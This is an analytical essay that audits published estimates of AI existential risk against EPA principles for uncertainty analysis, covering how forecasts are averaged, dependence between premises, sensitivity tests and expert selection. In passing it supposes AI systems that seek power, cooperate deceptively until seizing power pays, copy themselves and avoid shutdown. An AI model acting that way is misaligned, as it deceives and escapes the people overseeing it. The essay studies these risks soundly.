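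On the tournament's short-range questions, the Forecasting Research Institute found that taking the median improved accuracy by about one standard deviation over individual forecasters, which is some evidence for pooling. This doesn't show which average to use for extinction. Many of the short-range questions were about unlikely events that did not happen, and such questions tend to favour whichever average is lowest. The institute also found no correlation between short-range accuracy and beliefs about existential risk, so it could not use track records to decide which long-range forecasts to weight more heavily.

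Seven of the 163 forecasters answered exactly zero, and a single zero would make the geometric mean zero. Grilo left the zeros out, reasoning that nobody can be infinitely confident and that these forecasters probably meant "astronomically low". Replacing them with the lowest non-zero forecast would cut the geometric mean of odds from 0.0055% to 0.0023% a year, but the mean only from 0.120% to 0.115%. The median is also fairly insensitive to how zeros are handled, which is a good practical reason to report it. The simplest solution is to publish all three averages with the rule for handling zeros.

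### Is disagreement variability or uncertainty?

For condition 5, the spread of experts' answers counts as uncertainty because the experts disagree about a single future. It would count as variability only if the analysis were estimating what experts believe, since a larger survey would then describe their opinions more precisely without making them agree.

The disagreement that Karger and colleagues observed in the tournament can count as uncertainty even though it survived months of discussion. EPA says only that further study can sometimes reduce uncertainty, and the participants were mostly exchanging arguments rather than collecting new data.

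But the spread of answers is a poor measure of that uncertainty. It is too wide if respondents interpreted a question in different ways or made careless mistakes, and too narrow if they all overlook the same thing. EPA describes a similar problem with ordinary data, where standard analysis tends to overstate variability because it includes measurement errors and to understate uncertainty because it considers only random error. Bates says the weakest part of the argument is its reliance on a survey for the distribution.

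The MTAIR team distinguishes clearly between uncertainty about the outcome and variation among experts, but then misreads its own output. It says that about 10% of experts think the probability of catastrophe exceeds 17%. Of the nine reviewers with complete answers, two have products above 17%, and three of the twelve stated totals are above it. The curve describes imaginary reviewers, each assembled from separate draws for the six premises, and should be labeled that way.

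| Estimate | Distributions shown (5) | Choice justified, and spread labelled correctly (5) | Point estimate given and compared (7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith | Not met but achievable, by publishing a range or curve for each premise | Not met but achievable, since there are no curves yet to justify | Met |
| Bates | Met | Met | Met for the 18.7%; not met but achievable for explaining the gap between it and 1.6% |
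| MTAIR model | Met | Not met but achievable, by testing another curve and relabelling the output | Met |
| Tournament | Met, because anyone can plot the public data | Met for the median; not met but achievable for showing the effect of other averages | Met, since the median is itself a point estimate |
| Panel, Wave 9 | Not met but achievable, by publishing the individual answers | Not met but achievable, by reporting other averages beside the median | Met, for the same reason |

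## Do the premises rise and fall together?

In the toy case with six premises, the mean risk was 4.7% because each premise took its value of 0.3 or 0.9 independently. Suppose instead that one hidden fact, such as how hard it is to control an AI system's goals, sets all six at once. Every premise is then 0.9 in half the runs, giving a risk of 53.1%, and 0.3 in the other half, giving a risk of 0.07%. The mean is now 26.6%, nearly six times as high, although each premise has the same distribution as before.

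Condition 4 therefore requires assessors to discuss moderate to strong dependencies, include them in the calculation and show their effect on the output. EPA lists the ability to handle relationships between inputs as an advantage of Monte Carlo analysis, so an analyst who runs a simulation has little excuse for leaving dependencies out.

### Events and beliefs

Carlsmith multiplied six probabilities, each conditional on the earlier premises, so his arithmetic is valid however closely the events are connected. For example, suppose there is a 50% chance that alignment is hard and a 50% chance of an AI takeover, but a 90% chance of a takeover if alignment is hard. The chance of both is 50% × 90% = 45%, using the conditional probability as Carlsmith does. Multiplying the two 50% figures would give 25%, which is too low because it treats the events as unrelated.

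Separately, the probabilities a person assigns to different premises may depend on each other. Someone who thinks it is hard to build systems that do not seek power (premise 3) may also doubt that people could contain systems that do (premise 5). Among the nine reviewers who gave a number for every premise, the correlation between these two answers is 0.91. It is still 0.86 without Thorstad, whose answers of 0.1% and 0.5% are far below the others. The rank correlation, which EPA notes is generally more robust when a relationship does not follow a straight line, is 0.95. EPA doesn't define "moderate to strong", but these values must qualify.

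The identity that the MTAIR team used to answer Bates, E[xy] = E[x] × E[y] + cov(x, y), shows how this affects an average. The reviewers' average answers to premises 3 and 5 are 52.2% and 53.3%, which multiply to 27.8%. Multiplying each reviewer's own two answers and then averaging the results gives 35.3%, because the covariance adds 7.5 percentage points. Some pairs of premises are negatively correlated. Reviewers who thought APS systems were more likely to be possible by 2070 tended to see weaker incentives to build them, with a correlation of −0.43, so an analyst should include all the correlations, not only those that raise the estimate.

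### What mixing respondents removes

Bates's spreadsheet picks a different person's answer for each question. Applied to the reviewers, this method could combine Thorstad's 0.1% on premise 3 with Kokotajlo's 95% on premise 5, a pair no reviewer holds. Mixing people's answers this way preserves the spread of answers to each question but removes the covariance between questions. The MTAIR model does the same when it draws each premise from its own curve. *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* says that the covariances are "likely not really zero" but that the model does not represent them.

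Keeping each reviewer's answers together doubles the mean risk. Picking a reviewer at random for each of the six premises would give a mean of 5.6%, the product of the six average answers. Multiplying each reviewer's own answers and then averaging the nine results gives 11.2%. Kokotajlo and Lifland account for almost three-quarters of the 11.2%. Removing Kokotajlo lowers the two figures to 4.0% and 7.1%, so the gap does not depend on one person, though nine invited reviewers are still a very small sample.

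Bates acknowledged the problem in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, describing the method as "incredibly brittle" to correlated inputs. For example, if the best route to AGI turns out to be copying a human brain in software, alignment might be easy because the copy would already have human values. The answer the spreadsheet samples for alignment should therefore depend on the one it samples for the arrival of AGI. Bates experimented with a fix and concluded that it needed a better statistician.

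In later exchanges with readers, Bates called dependence between the premises the strongest argument against the method and reported that the survey answers were more correlated than chance would produce. More of the correlation was positive than negative, and most of it involved the alignment question. One reader proposed a simple check: multiply each respondent's own answers and compare the results with those from mixing different respondents' answers.

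| | Answers mixed at random | Each respondent's own answers |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 9.6% | 17.3% |
| Bates's geometric mean | 1.6% | 2.3% |

Bates took this as a sign that mixing might be lowering the result by about half. That seemed large enough to matter but not large enough to invalidate an estimate with order-of-magnitude uncertainty.

Neither row is easy to interpret, however. The reported mean of 9.6% is about half the 18.7% that independent draws should give, and nobody has explained the gap. If 9.6% is correct, the links between answers add nearly eight percentage points to the risk, but if the true figure is near 18.7%, they have almost no net effect.

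The geometric mean is a poor test for dependence, because averaging logarithms gives the same result whether or not the answers are correlated. In the toy case, it is 2.0% either way. Bates explained in the discussion under *'Dissolving' AI Risk* that the 1.6% is, strictly speaking, a geometric mean of odds. Dependence can change a geometric mean of odds, but only slightly when most results are small. Skipped questions may account for much of the rise to 2.3%.

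There is also a case for mixing answers from different respondents, because it may remove some of the error caused by temperament. If a respondent gives high answers throughout because they are gloomy, the links between those answers reflect the respondent and not the world. The survey can't separate temperament from insight, but keeping the links seems the better default because the premises have plausible common causes. Carlsmith points out that very rapid progress would leave less time to learn from failures and correct them, which would probably raise the probabilities of premises 3, 4 and 5 together.

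### The multiple-stage fallacy

Some critics think a chain of premises lowers the answer even when one person supplies every number. Yudkowsky argues in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy* that people who multiply probabilities across a list of stages tend to make three mistakes. They fail to update on the earlier stages having happened, they overlook routes that skip a stage, and they prefer middling probabilities. Because of the last habit, adding stages can push almost any estimate towards zero. Ten stages at 80% each multiply to about 11%.

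Yudkowsky's main example is from August 2015, when the forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican presidential nomination. Silver gave Trump a 50% chance at each stage, which made his overall chance about 2%. After Trump had passed four stages, Silver's numbers implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, but the prediction-market estimate was 74%. Yudkowsky suspects that Silver judged the later stages using his original view of Trump, instead of the view he would have had after seeing Trump pass the first four.

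The toy case shows how large this error can be. Someone who gives even odds to all six premises having a probability of 0.9 or all having a probability of 0.3 should answer 60% for the first premise. If that premise comes true, the 0.9 world becomes more likely, so the answer for the second should be 75%. The remaining answers should be about 84%, 88%, 89% and 90%, and the product of all six is 26.6%. Someone who forgets to update and answers 60% six times gets 4.7%. When one person updates correctly, their conditional probabilities already account for the dependence between their beliefs and need no further correction.

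The Trump example is a single case, which Yudkowsky chose after the surprise. He also criticised Jeff Kaufman, who had used a long list of stages to estimate whether cryonics (freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them) would work. Kaufman replied that his probabilities were already conditional, and that he would like to see more examples of the approach, and whether it had been useful, before anyone called it a fallacy. That seems fair, because a method that produces one bad forecast may still do better than the alternatives over a hundred forecasts.

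Carlsmith anticipated all three criticisms in his report. He accepts that catastrophe could happen even if some premises are false, which makes his product a lower bound. But he argues that compressing the argument, or forecasting the conclusion directly, can hide how many things have to happen. Someone who asks only "Will AI disempower humanity?" may forget that people must build such systems, deploy them and fail to stop them. He adds that a bias in one method does not make another method better.

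His shorter and reversed versions of the argument also gave about 5%, but he didn't think the check proved much because he was so used to the original six premises. His comments on premise 4 say that it is much more likely if the earlier premises are true, so he was at least trying to update. It's impossible to tell from the numbers whether he updated enough. Raising premise 4 from 65% to 75% and premise 5 from 40% to 50% would increase his estimate from 5.1% to 7.4%.

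Bates's survey allows a rough test. The direct answers averaged 23.2%, while multiplying the steps gave 18.7%. For the self-described experts, the figures were 39.1% and 29.6%. Both gaps are in the direction Yudkowsky would predict, but the direct figures are only about a quarter to a third higher, whereas failing to update made nearly a sixfold difference in the toy case.

We would also expect a gap in this direction from Carlsmith's argument, since people who answer directly may overlook some of the steps. The survey therefore can't show which method is more accurate. It does suggest that the choice of method made fairly little difference for this group, unless respondents adjusted one answer to fit the other.

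Even the direction of the gap is uncertain. The direct question covered only out-of-control AGI, and respondents who missed this restriction would in effect have skipped the step about deliberate misuse. Without that step, the multiplied figure is 30%, higher than the direct figure. A cleaner experiment would randomly assign people to answer either the direct question or the questions about the premises.

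The reviewers' stated totals are even less useful as a test, because all except Kokotajlo's are so close to the products of their premise probabilities that the reviewers probably just multiplied.

### Forecasters who share information

Forecast aggregates have no chain of premises, but their contributors can all be wrong in the same direction. If forecasters read the same articles and discuss them with each other, each additional forecast provides less new evidence. For a simple average of n equally reliable forecasts, the equivalent number of independent ones is

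n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

where r is the correlation between any two forecasters' errors. The formula is only a rough guide for medians, but it shows how quickly the benefit of a large group disappears.

| Correlation between errors | 88 superforecasters are worth | 30 AI experts are worth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88 | 30 |
| 0.1 | 9.1 | 7.7 |
| 0.3 | 3.2 | 3.1 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 1.9 |

Nobody can measure r for extinction by 2100 before then. An analyst could get a rough value from the tournament's short-range questions, whose answers are now known. Participants also made forecasts alone before joining their teams, so the analyst could check whether teammates' forecasts moved closer together afterwards.

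Sharing information doesn't always produce agreement. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes another project that brought together 22 generalist forecasters and domain experts who disagreed about the danger from AI. People who have heard each other's arguments may make better forecasts, but an agency shouldn't treat their final answers as 22 separate pieces of evidence, even if the two sides still disagree.

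The panel's scenario questions also raise the original problem of linked beliefs. Suppose half the experts put the chance of rapid progress at 40% and the risk in that scenario at 16%, while the other half say 10% and 4%. Multiplying the averages, 25% and 10%, gives a 2.5% risk from rapid progress. Multiplying each expert's two answers and then averaging the results gives 3.4%. The institute could avoid the error by asking every expert for both probabilities and multiplying them before averaging.

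### Running a range of assumptions

When data on dependence are lacking, EPA's principle 14 allows the assessor to try a range of assumptions. In the toy case, we can set all six premises together in some share of the runs and separately in the rest. That share equals the correlation between any two premises.

| Assumed correlation | Mean risk | Geometric mean | Runs with a risk above 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
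| 0 | 4.7% | 2.0% | 1.6% |
| 0.25 | 10.2% | 2.0% | 13.7% |
| 0.5 | 15.6% | 2.0% | 25.8% |
| 0.75 | 21.1% | 2.0% | 37.9% |
| 1 | 26.6% | 2.0% | 50% |

Negative dependence would lower the mean, but never below 2.0%, the result if exactly three premises are at 0.9 in every run. An assessor who knew nothing about how the premises depend on each other could therefore report that the mean lies between 2.0% and 26.6%.

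The MTAIR team could do much the same with the nine reviewers. Treating the premises as independent gives a mean of 5.6%, and using the reviewers' actual combinations of answers gives 11.2%. For complete dependence, the team would create one imaginary reviewer with the highest answer on every premise, another with the second-highest, and so on, which gives about 17%. Publishing these three figures, with the upper percentiles for each case, would satisfy condition 4.

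Carlsmith seems to get his range of about 1% to 40% by lowering or raising the probabilities of all his premises together, which resembles complete dependence. He mentions that random sampling gave a narrower range but missed some kinds of correlation.

For Bates, EPA's first principle also requires later versions of an analysis to include any dependence that the analyst has found to have a significant effect.

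| Estimate | Dependence discussed | Included in the calculation | Effect on the result shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith | Met | Met, through conditional probabilities | Not met but achievable, by publishing the low and high values |
| Bates | Met | Not met but achievable, by drawing whole respondents | Not met but achievable, by explaining the 9.6% |
| MTAIR model | Met, though only in a side note | Not met but achievable, by drawing whole reviewers or linking the curves | Not met but achievable, by reporting the three cases |
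| Tournament | Met for how forecasters shared information | Not met but achievable, by estimating r from short-range questions | Not met but achievable, by showing results for several values of r |
| Panel, Wave 9 | Not met but achievable, by stating what experts saw of each other's views | Not met but achievable, by combining scenarios person by person | Not met but achievable, as for the tournament |

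## What drives the result, and is it numerically stable?

Condition 3 requires sensitivity analyses, and EPA wants them to rank the inputs by how much each contributes to the uncertainty in the output. Carlsmith used low and high values for his premises to get a range of about 1% to 40%. That range shows how uncertain he was overall, but not which premises contributed most to that uncertainty.

In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, Bates's preferred conclusion is that the risk is more likely than not to be below 3%. About 51% of the runs in the main simulation gave a risk that low. Bates reran the simulation with only the 14 self-described experts, and again with the answers of Carlsmith and his reviewers, adjusted to assume that AGI arrives. The share below 3% dropped to between 35% and 40% in both reruns, so the conclusion no longer held. Bates reports the drop but emphasises that the general pattern,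 with many low-risk results and a few very high ones, stayed the same.

A little over half of the gap between the experts and the full group comes from one question, whether a misbehaving AGI would go on to disempower humanity, although Bates concluded that this question accounted for almost all of it. The experts' average answer was 75.9%, against 57.0% for all respondents. Substituting only the experts' answer to that question raises the product of the full group's averages from 18.7% to 24.9%, while substituting their answers to all six raises it to 29.6%. Much of the remaining gap comes from the step about deliberate misuse.

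Bates also separated the simulated results below 3% from those above 35% and compared the answers that produced them. The question about containing a misbehaving AGI, which corresponds to Carlsmith's premise 5, was again the most informative. Bates calls the difficulty of alignment, which corresponds to premise 3, the best early sign of whether we live in a low-risk or a high-risk world.

### Testing one premise at a time

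A common sensitivity test changes each input by the same percentage, but it cannot rank inputs that are multiplied together. Cutting the probability of any of Carlsmith's premises by 10% lowers his estimate from 5.1% to 4.6%. One premise can affect the estimate more than another only if its probability could plausibly change by a larger percentage.

The table varies one premise at a time and keeps the other five at Carlsmith's values. Setting a premise to certainty shows how high the estimate could go if only that premise changed. For a more realistic range, the table also uses the second-lowest and second-highest answers from the nine reviewers who gave a number for every premise.

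| Premise | Carlsmith's value | Result if certain | Reviewers' range | Result over that range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. APS systems are possible and affordable | 65% | 7.9% | 30% to 77% | 2.4% to 6.1% |
| 2. Strong incentives to build them | 80% | 6.4% | 50% to 90% | 3.2% to 5.8% |
| 3. Much harder to build safe ones | 40% | 12.8% | 15% to 75% | 1.9% to 9.6% |
| 4. Over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 7.9% | 30% to 90% | 2.4% to 7.1% |
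| 5. Roughly everyone loses power | 40% | 12.8% | 20% to 90% | 2.6% to 11.6% |
| 6. This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.4% | 70% to 98% | 3.8% to 5.3% |

Premises 3 and 5 matter most on both tests. Varying either one across the reviewers' range changes the result about fivefold, while varying premise 6 changes it only 1.4-fold. Varying premises 3 and 5 together moves the estimate from 1.0% to 21.7%. It is realistic to vary them together because reviewers who gave a high answer to one usually gave a high answer to the other.

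Moving all six premises to the ends of the reviewers' range gives estimates of 0.09% and 41%. The upper figure is close to Carlsmith's 40%, but the lower one is less than a tenth of his 1%. His low-end inputs were apparently much less optimistic than those of some reviewers.

The ranking depends partly on leaving out the most extreme answers. If we remove only Thorstad, who gave premise 3 a probability of 0.1%, and use the full range of the other eight reviewers, premise 4 comes first because one anonymous reviewer gave it 10%. Nine people are too few to settle the order. Still, Bates's tests used different respondents and also pointed to premises 3 and 5, so further work seems best focused on those two.

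Carlsmith's discussion of premise 5 shows why his estimate for it could move so far. He thinks early failures might lead to product recalls, new laws or even large-scale bans, and he notes that countries have held back from nuclear power and human cloning. But a misaligned system might cooperate for years after deployment, until seizing power becomes worth the risk. Careful developers might also fall behind careless ones if safety makes their systems slower or more expensive. Research could probably reduce the uncertainty about some of these points, such as the cost of safety measures, well before 2070.

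EPA allows an assessor to treat unimportant inputs as single numbers if the report explains why. Bates could have done this with the question about incentives to build AGI, where the average answer was 97.2%. Setting it to 100% would raise the overall estimate only from 18.7% to 19.2%. Respondents could then have spent the time saved on more detailed questions about containment.

### Inputs from 2021

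The evidence on premise 1 has changed most visibly since Carlsmith wrote. He gave a 65% chance that APS systems, which combine advanced abilities, planning and strategic awareness, would be possible and affordable by 2070. By late 2026, AI agents often complete software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and AI has proved mathematical conjectures that had been open for decades. AI therefore largely has the first two properties. Strategic awareness is harder to test, but with 44 years left until 2070, 65% is clearly too low.

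Premise 2 also needs updating. Carlsmith's 20% doubt came mainly from the possibility that people would do most tasks with collections of specialised systems that do not plan. Companies now build and sell AI agents on a large scale, which makes this much less likely.

If we treat premises 1 and 2 as certain and leave the rest unchanged, the estimate rises from 5.1% to 9.9%. This is a rough upper limit on the effect of updating those two premises, and nearly all the remaining uncertainty is now in premises 3, 4 and 5. With the first two still treated as certain, the reviewers' range for premise 3 alone would give results from 3.7% to 18.5%.

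However, updating only the first two premises would be a mistake, because the later probabilities are conditional on them. Carlsmith's 40% for premise 3 averaged over many possible arrival dates, and he noted that 50 years is a long time to make progress on safety. If the systems arrive in the 2020s, researchers will have had only a few years, which is a reason to raise the 40%. He also thought that training systems strongly against visible power-seeking might help a lot, so good results from such training would be a reason to lower it. A proper update would re-estimate all six premises and put a date on each.

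### Changing the structure

The chain of premises is itself an assumption, and under EPA's first principle, assessors should try plausible alternative models. Carlsmith's shorter version has three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%. The 35% is lower than the 40% he gave premise 3 in the longer version because it doesn't assume strong incentives to build the systems. He expects that without those incentives, fewer unsafe systems would look attractive enough to deploy.

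The short version of Carlsmith's argument provides a check on the long one. Every scenario that satisfies the long version's six premises also satisfies the short version's three, so the short version should give a probability at least as high. It gives 4.6%, compared with 5.1% for the long version. Raising the short version's last premise from 20% to 23% would remove the inconsistency. The difference is small, and Carlsmith treats differences of this size as noise, but an auditor can find it only by comparing the two structures. His positive versions, which list ways to avoid catastrophe, can't provide a similar check because they use the same probabilities subtracted from 100%.

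Some critics want a larger change. *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, contrasts Carlsmith's chain with Soares's view that any one of several conditions could cause a catastrophe.

Lifland, another of Carlsmith's reviewers, made a similar objection by comparing the problem to strategy board games. Good players look for positions from which they are likely to win, and Lifland thinks we should ask how likely we are to reach a state in which nobody will deploy a system that disempowers humanity. Carlsmith's chain may instead lead people to picture one system or one developer. If 20 developers can build such systems, and each independently has a 3% chance of ever deploying a dangerous one, the chance that at least one of them does is about 46%. Someone who pictures a single typical developer would put the risk at 3%.

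Carlsmith replied that asking about good outcomes in general would bring in too much, including misuse of AI and risks unrelated to AI. He agreed that it is important to ask whether the world reaches a state in which nobody deploys such systems.

The structure doesn't determine the answer. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Soares used Carlsmith's three-premise version and still reached 77%. Nearly two-thirds of the remaining 23% comes from the chance that the systems don't arrive by 2070. If a chain covers every route to catastrophe and a person's probabilities are consistent, counting the ways to fail must give the same result as counting the ways to succeed. The structure matters when it leaves out some routes or changes the answers people give.

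Carlsmith made only a small allowance for the routes to catastrophe he left out, such as someone building a dangerous system out of curiosity. Nobody has measured how people's answers depend on whether they are given a list of steps to catastrophe or a list of steps to safety. A researcher could do so by randomly giving each list to half of a group.

Without such an experiment, an assessor can weight each model and average the results, as a reader suggested in the discussion under *'Dissolving' AI Risk*. A 90% weight on Carlsmith's 5.1% and a 10% weight on Soares's 77% gives 12.3%, slightly less than Carlsmith's estimate would be if premise 3 or premise 5 were certain. The reader also guessed that a survey built around Soares's view would overestimate the risk, just as Carlsmith's structure might underestimate it.

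A different structure can also lower the estimate. If there is a 10% chance that AI would eventually cause a catastrophe, but a 30% chance that researchers would find a lasting solution before it did, the risk is 7%. Carlsmith's chain has no step for the possibility that a solution comes first, so each person has to account for it within the other premises.

### Conditional forecasts as a substitute for a formula

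An aggregate of forecasts has no premises to vary, but forecasters can say how much their answer would change if they learned that another event had happened. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues used this method in April and May 2023 with two groups of 11 people who disagreed strongly about AI risk. The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts. The concerned participants were all domain experts, referred by the effective altruism community and by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project.

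Over eight weeks the participants read background material, held online discussions and video calls, and made forecasts. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. The participants looked for "cruxes", questions whose answers would change people's views on the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100. Most of the answers were due by 2030. Existential catastrophe here meant human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

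For each possible crux, a forecaster gives the probability of the event and the probability of catastrophe if it happens. The probability of catastrophe if it doesn't happen then follows from

P(catastrophe) = P(event) × P(catastrophe if event) + P(no event) × P(catastrophe if no event)

Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate a fairly informative question with a concerned participant whose estimate starts at 25%. If an event with a 20% chance happens, the estimate falls to 6.2%. Otherwise it rises to 29.7%. The average change, weighted by the probability of each outcome, is 7.5 percentage points. A sceptic who starts at 1% might move to 3.37% if a different event happens and to 0.41% if it doesn't, an average change of 0.9 points.

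An auditor can also use the same equation to find inconsistent answers. If a forecaster puts the overall risk at 1%, the chance of the event at 20% and the risk given the event at 10%, the risk without the event would have to be negative. They could run this check on every answer in a few minutes.

One of the best questions was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find before 2030 that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. For the median pair of one sceptic and one concerned participant, learning the answer would be expected to narrow the gap between their estimates by only about 5%, from 22.7 to 21.5 percentage points.

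The sceptics' median moved from 0.10% to 0.12% over the project, and the concerned group's from 25% to 20%. The small effect of even a very good question suggests that the headline figures depend mostly on beliefs that nobody can test by 2030. Rosenberg and colleagues point out that if one question could settle much of the disagreement, the two groups would probably disagree less already. The researchers also don't know how the questions are related, so the combined effect of several answers might be larger or smaller than the sum of their separate effects.

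Both groups expected powerful AI to arrive. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. They disagreed about how soon AI would go far beyond that level, how often it would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. Most of these disagreements bear on Carlsmith's premises 3 and 5, which also had the largest effects in the one-at-a-time test.

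The result also depended heavily on the deadline and the outcome. The concerned group's estimate for catastrophe by 2100 was about 170 times the sceptics'. For a broader set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years, including a large fall in human well-being, the concerned group's median was 40% and the sceptics' was 30%.

The expert panel's Wave 9 questions already work as conditional forecasts. The median expert's estimate for 2100 rises from 2% under slow AI progress to 10% under rapid progress. This does not necessarily conflict with the 2023 project, in which progress in many AI capabilities was not a strong crux. A crux in that project was a question about a specific development, while the panel compared two very different versions of 2030. Faster progress could also raise both sides' estimates without bringing them closer together. The panel could add questions about safety research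 or government responses to test whether these matter as much as the speed of progress.

### Simulation error and survey error

Condition 6 concerns whether the middle and the upper tail of the output would stay the same if someone repeated the computation. About 38% of Bates's 5,000 runs fell into the lowest category of risk. The standard error of that share, which is the typical difference between one simulation and an unlimited number of runs, is

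√(0.38 × 0.62 ÷ 5,000) = 0.0069, or about 0.7 percentage points

In the upper tail, 5% of runs have a risk of 50% or more, and that share has a standard error of about 0.3 percentage points. Both figures are stable enough for most purposes. Bates could confirm this by splitting the runs into five batches of 1,000 and comparing the results, which is close to what EPA recommends.

Whether 5,000 runs are enough depends on the conclusion. Murphy, Harcum and colleagues (2026) make this point about the centre, the tail and the resulting management decision in *Number of Simulations*, a presentation on environmental modelling for the Chesapeake Bay Program. Bates's claim that the risk is more likely than not to be below 3% rests on about 51% of runs falling below that level. That share is only about 1.4 standard errors above one half, so a rerun could put it below half. Using 100,000 runs would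 reduce the standard error to 0.16 percentage points and settle whether the share is above half for these 42 respondents.

There are about 5.5 billion ways to pick one of the 42 respondents for each of the six questions. A program that worked through them all would have no simulation error, but its answer would still depend on which 42 people took the survey.

The nine reviewers of Carlsmith's report illustrate the difference between simulation error and survey error. Multiplying each reviewer's own answers together gives nine products with a mean of 11.2%. If a computer drew one of these products at random 5,000 times, the mean of the draws would have a standard error of only 0.2 percentage points. To estimate the survey error, we can repeatedly draw nine reviewers at random from the nine, allowing repeats, and calculate the mean for each group. The standard error is then 4.8 points, more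 than 20 times as large. The median is also unstable. It is 3.5% for the original nine, but ranges from 0.5% to 11.4% across the middle 94% of the resampled groups.

Bates could do the same with the survey by drawing 42 respondents with repeats allowed, keeping each person's six answers together, and running the full simulation on the new group. Repeating this 1,000 times would take 5 million multiplications, which a desktop computer can do easily. The procedure uses the same two loops as the example of the village with one untested well, but the outer loop varies the respondents.

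The size of the result is hard to predict without the individual answers. As a rough guide, if 38% of 42 people held some opinion, the standard error of that share would be 7.5 percentage points, about 11 times the simulation error. Resampling would also miss any bias that all the volunteers shared.

For a median of direct forecasts, a simple alternative is to sort the individual forecasts and read an approximate 95% interval for the median off the list. With 30 independent forecasters, the interval runs from the 10th-lowest forecast to the 21st-lowest. With 88, it runs from the 35th to the 54th.

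| Estimate | Sensitivity (3) | Numerical stability (6) |
|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith | Met for the overall range and the shorter version; not met but achievable for ranking the premises | Does not apply, since the 5% involves no random draws |
| Bates | Met, although the tests weaken the preferred conclusion | Not met but achievable, by comparing batches of runs and resampling respondents |
| MTAIR model | Met for the effect of wider uncertainty; not met but achievable for ranking the inputs | Not met but achievable, by repeating the run and explaining why the top tenth starts at 15% in one place and 17% in another |
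| Tournament | Met for the effect of who answers; not met but achievable for a wider set of conditional forecasts | Met, since a median needs no random draws and anyone can resample the public data |
| Panel, Wave 9 | Met for the speed of AI progress; not met but achievable for other causes | Not met but achievable, by publishing the individual answers |

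## Who the experts are and what must be disclosed about them

Resampling Bates's 42 respondents would show how much the result depends on which of them happened to answer, but not whether Bates surveyed the right group. Principle 6 allows expert judgement if the analyst is explicit about it and highlights it wherever it appreciably affects the result. Every input to the AI estimates is someone's judgement, so judgement affects every part of the result.

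Who counts as an expert can also change the risk estimate. In Bates's survey, the answers of the 14 self-described experts implied a higher risk than those of the full group.

### What makes someone an expert

In a footnote to principle 6, EPA borrows a definition from the National Council on Radiation Protection and Measurements, a US scientific body. It has four parts:

1. training and experience that give the person superior knowledge of the subject;
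2. access to the relevant information;
3. an ability to process that information and use it effectively;
4. recognition, by peers or by the people running the study, as qualified to judge the assumptions, models and inputs at the level of detail required.

Bates's 14 experts rated themselves, which does not satisfy the fourth part. Some may be leading researchers, but readers cannot tell.

Nobody has experience of an AI catastrophe, but experts often estimate things they have rarely or never seen. EPA's *Expert Elicitation Task Force White Paper* (2011), which is a task force's advice and not official policy, gives the example of estimating how often a nuclear reactor's coolant system would rupture. Engineers can base that estimate on long experience with pipes and valves. Someone estimating whether AI systems would permanently disempower humanity has much less to base it on. Each group that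 researchers usually ask meets only part of the definition of an expert.

| Group | Knowledge | Information | Ability to use it | Recognition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers | Strong on how AI systems work, weaker on how societies respond | Best access, especially inside AI companies | Seldom tested on forecasts | Yes, for research |
| Superforecasters | Mostly general | Mostly public sources | Tested on short-range questions | Yes, for forecasting |
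| Risk specialists | Strong on the arguments about catastrophe | Mostly public sources | Seldom tested on forecasts | Yes, within a small field |

Judging Carlsmith's premises requires several kinds of knowledge. AI researchers are the obvious people to ask about premise 3, the difficulty of building systems that do not seek power. Premise 5, on whether the problem grows until nearly everyone loses power, depends at least as much on how governments, companies and armies would react as on the technology. Premise 6 is largely a value judgement, and EPA's task force limits expert elicitation to scientific questions.

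The task force describes dividing such a problem among specialists. One group estimates how much of a chemical reaches the body at a given exposure, and another estimates how many deaths that internal dose would cause. In all three premise models, the same people answered questions about every stage. Dividing the premises among specialists would use their knowledge better. But it would break the links between one person's answers, and those links doubled the mean risk among Carlsmith's reviewers. The second group would therefore have to answer several times, under different assumptions about what the first group had found.

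There may also be questions on which nobody is an expert. *Use (and abuse) of expert elicitation in support of decision making* separates topics on which experts know enough to make informed predictions from those on which they do not. EPA's task force thinks elicitation may not be worthwhile if the data are too sparse for experts to form judgements, or if the problem is more political than technical. It also cites a 1973 study by Mazur, who found that experts performed like non-experts on controversial issues such as nuclear power and water fluoridation, and that many of their conflicts came from arguing about different points.

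By that standard, it is easier to be an expert on some of Carlsmith's premises than on others. There is now plenty of evidence about whether people can and want to build capable AI agents, but very little about whether a society could regain control from them.

### Who was invited and who accepted

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel has the most detailed public record of recruitment. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, explain that they wanted to recruit the people policymakers would be most likely to consult. They drew up lists from highly cited papers, leading conferences, AI companies and policy institutes. The table compares the size of each list with the number of people on it who completed at least one survey.

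| Field | People listed | Took part | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer science | 719 | 61 | 8.5% |
| Economics | 773 | 66 | 8.5% |
| AI industry | 1,640 | 57 | 3.5% |
| Policy | 881 | 96 | 10.9% |
| Total | 4,013 | 280 | 7.0% |

If the institute did not contact everyone on its lists, the true response rates are higher. The panel had 339 experts in all, and the other 59 probably came mainly from the 172 people whom invitees recommended. The institute also invited 67 superforecasters, and 60 took part, a much higher rate than among the experts.

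A low response rate does little harm if the experts who accept resemble those who decline, but it can skew the panel if they differ. For example, if 20% of experts are very worried about AI and they are twice as likely as the others to accept, they would make up a third of the panel.

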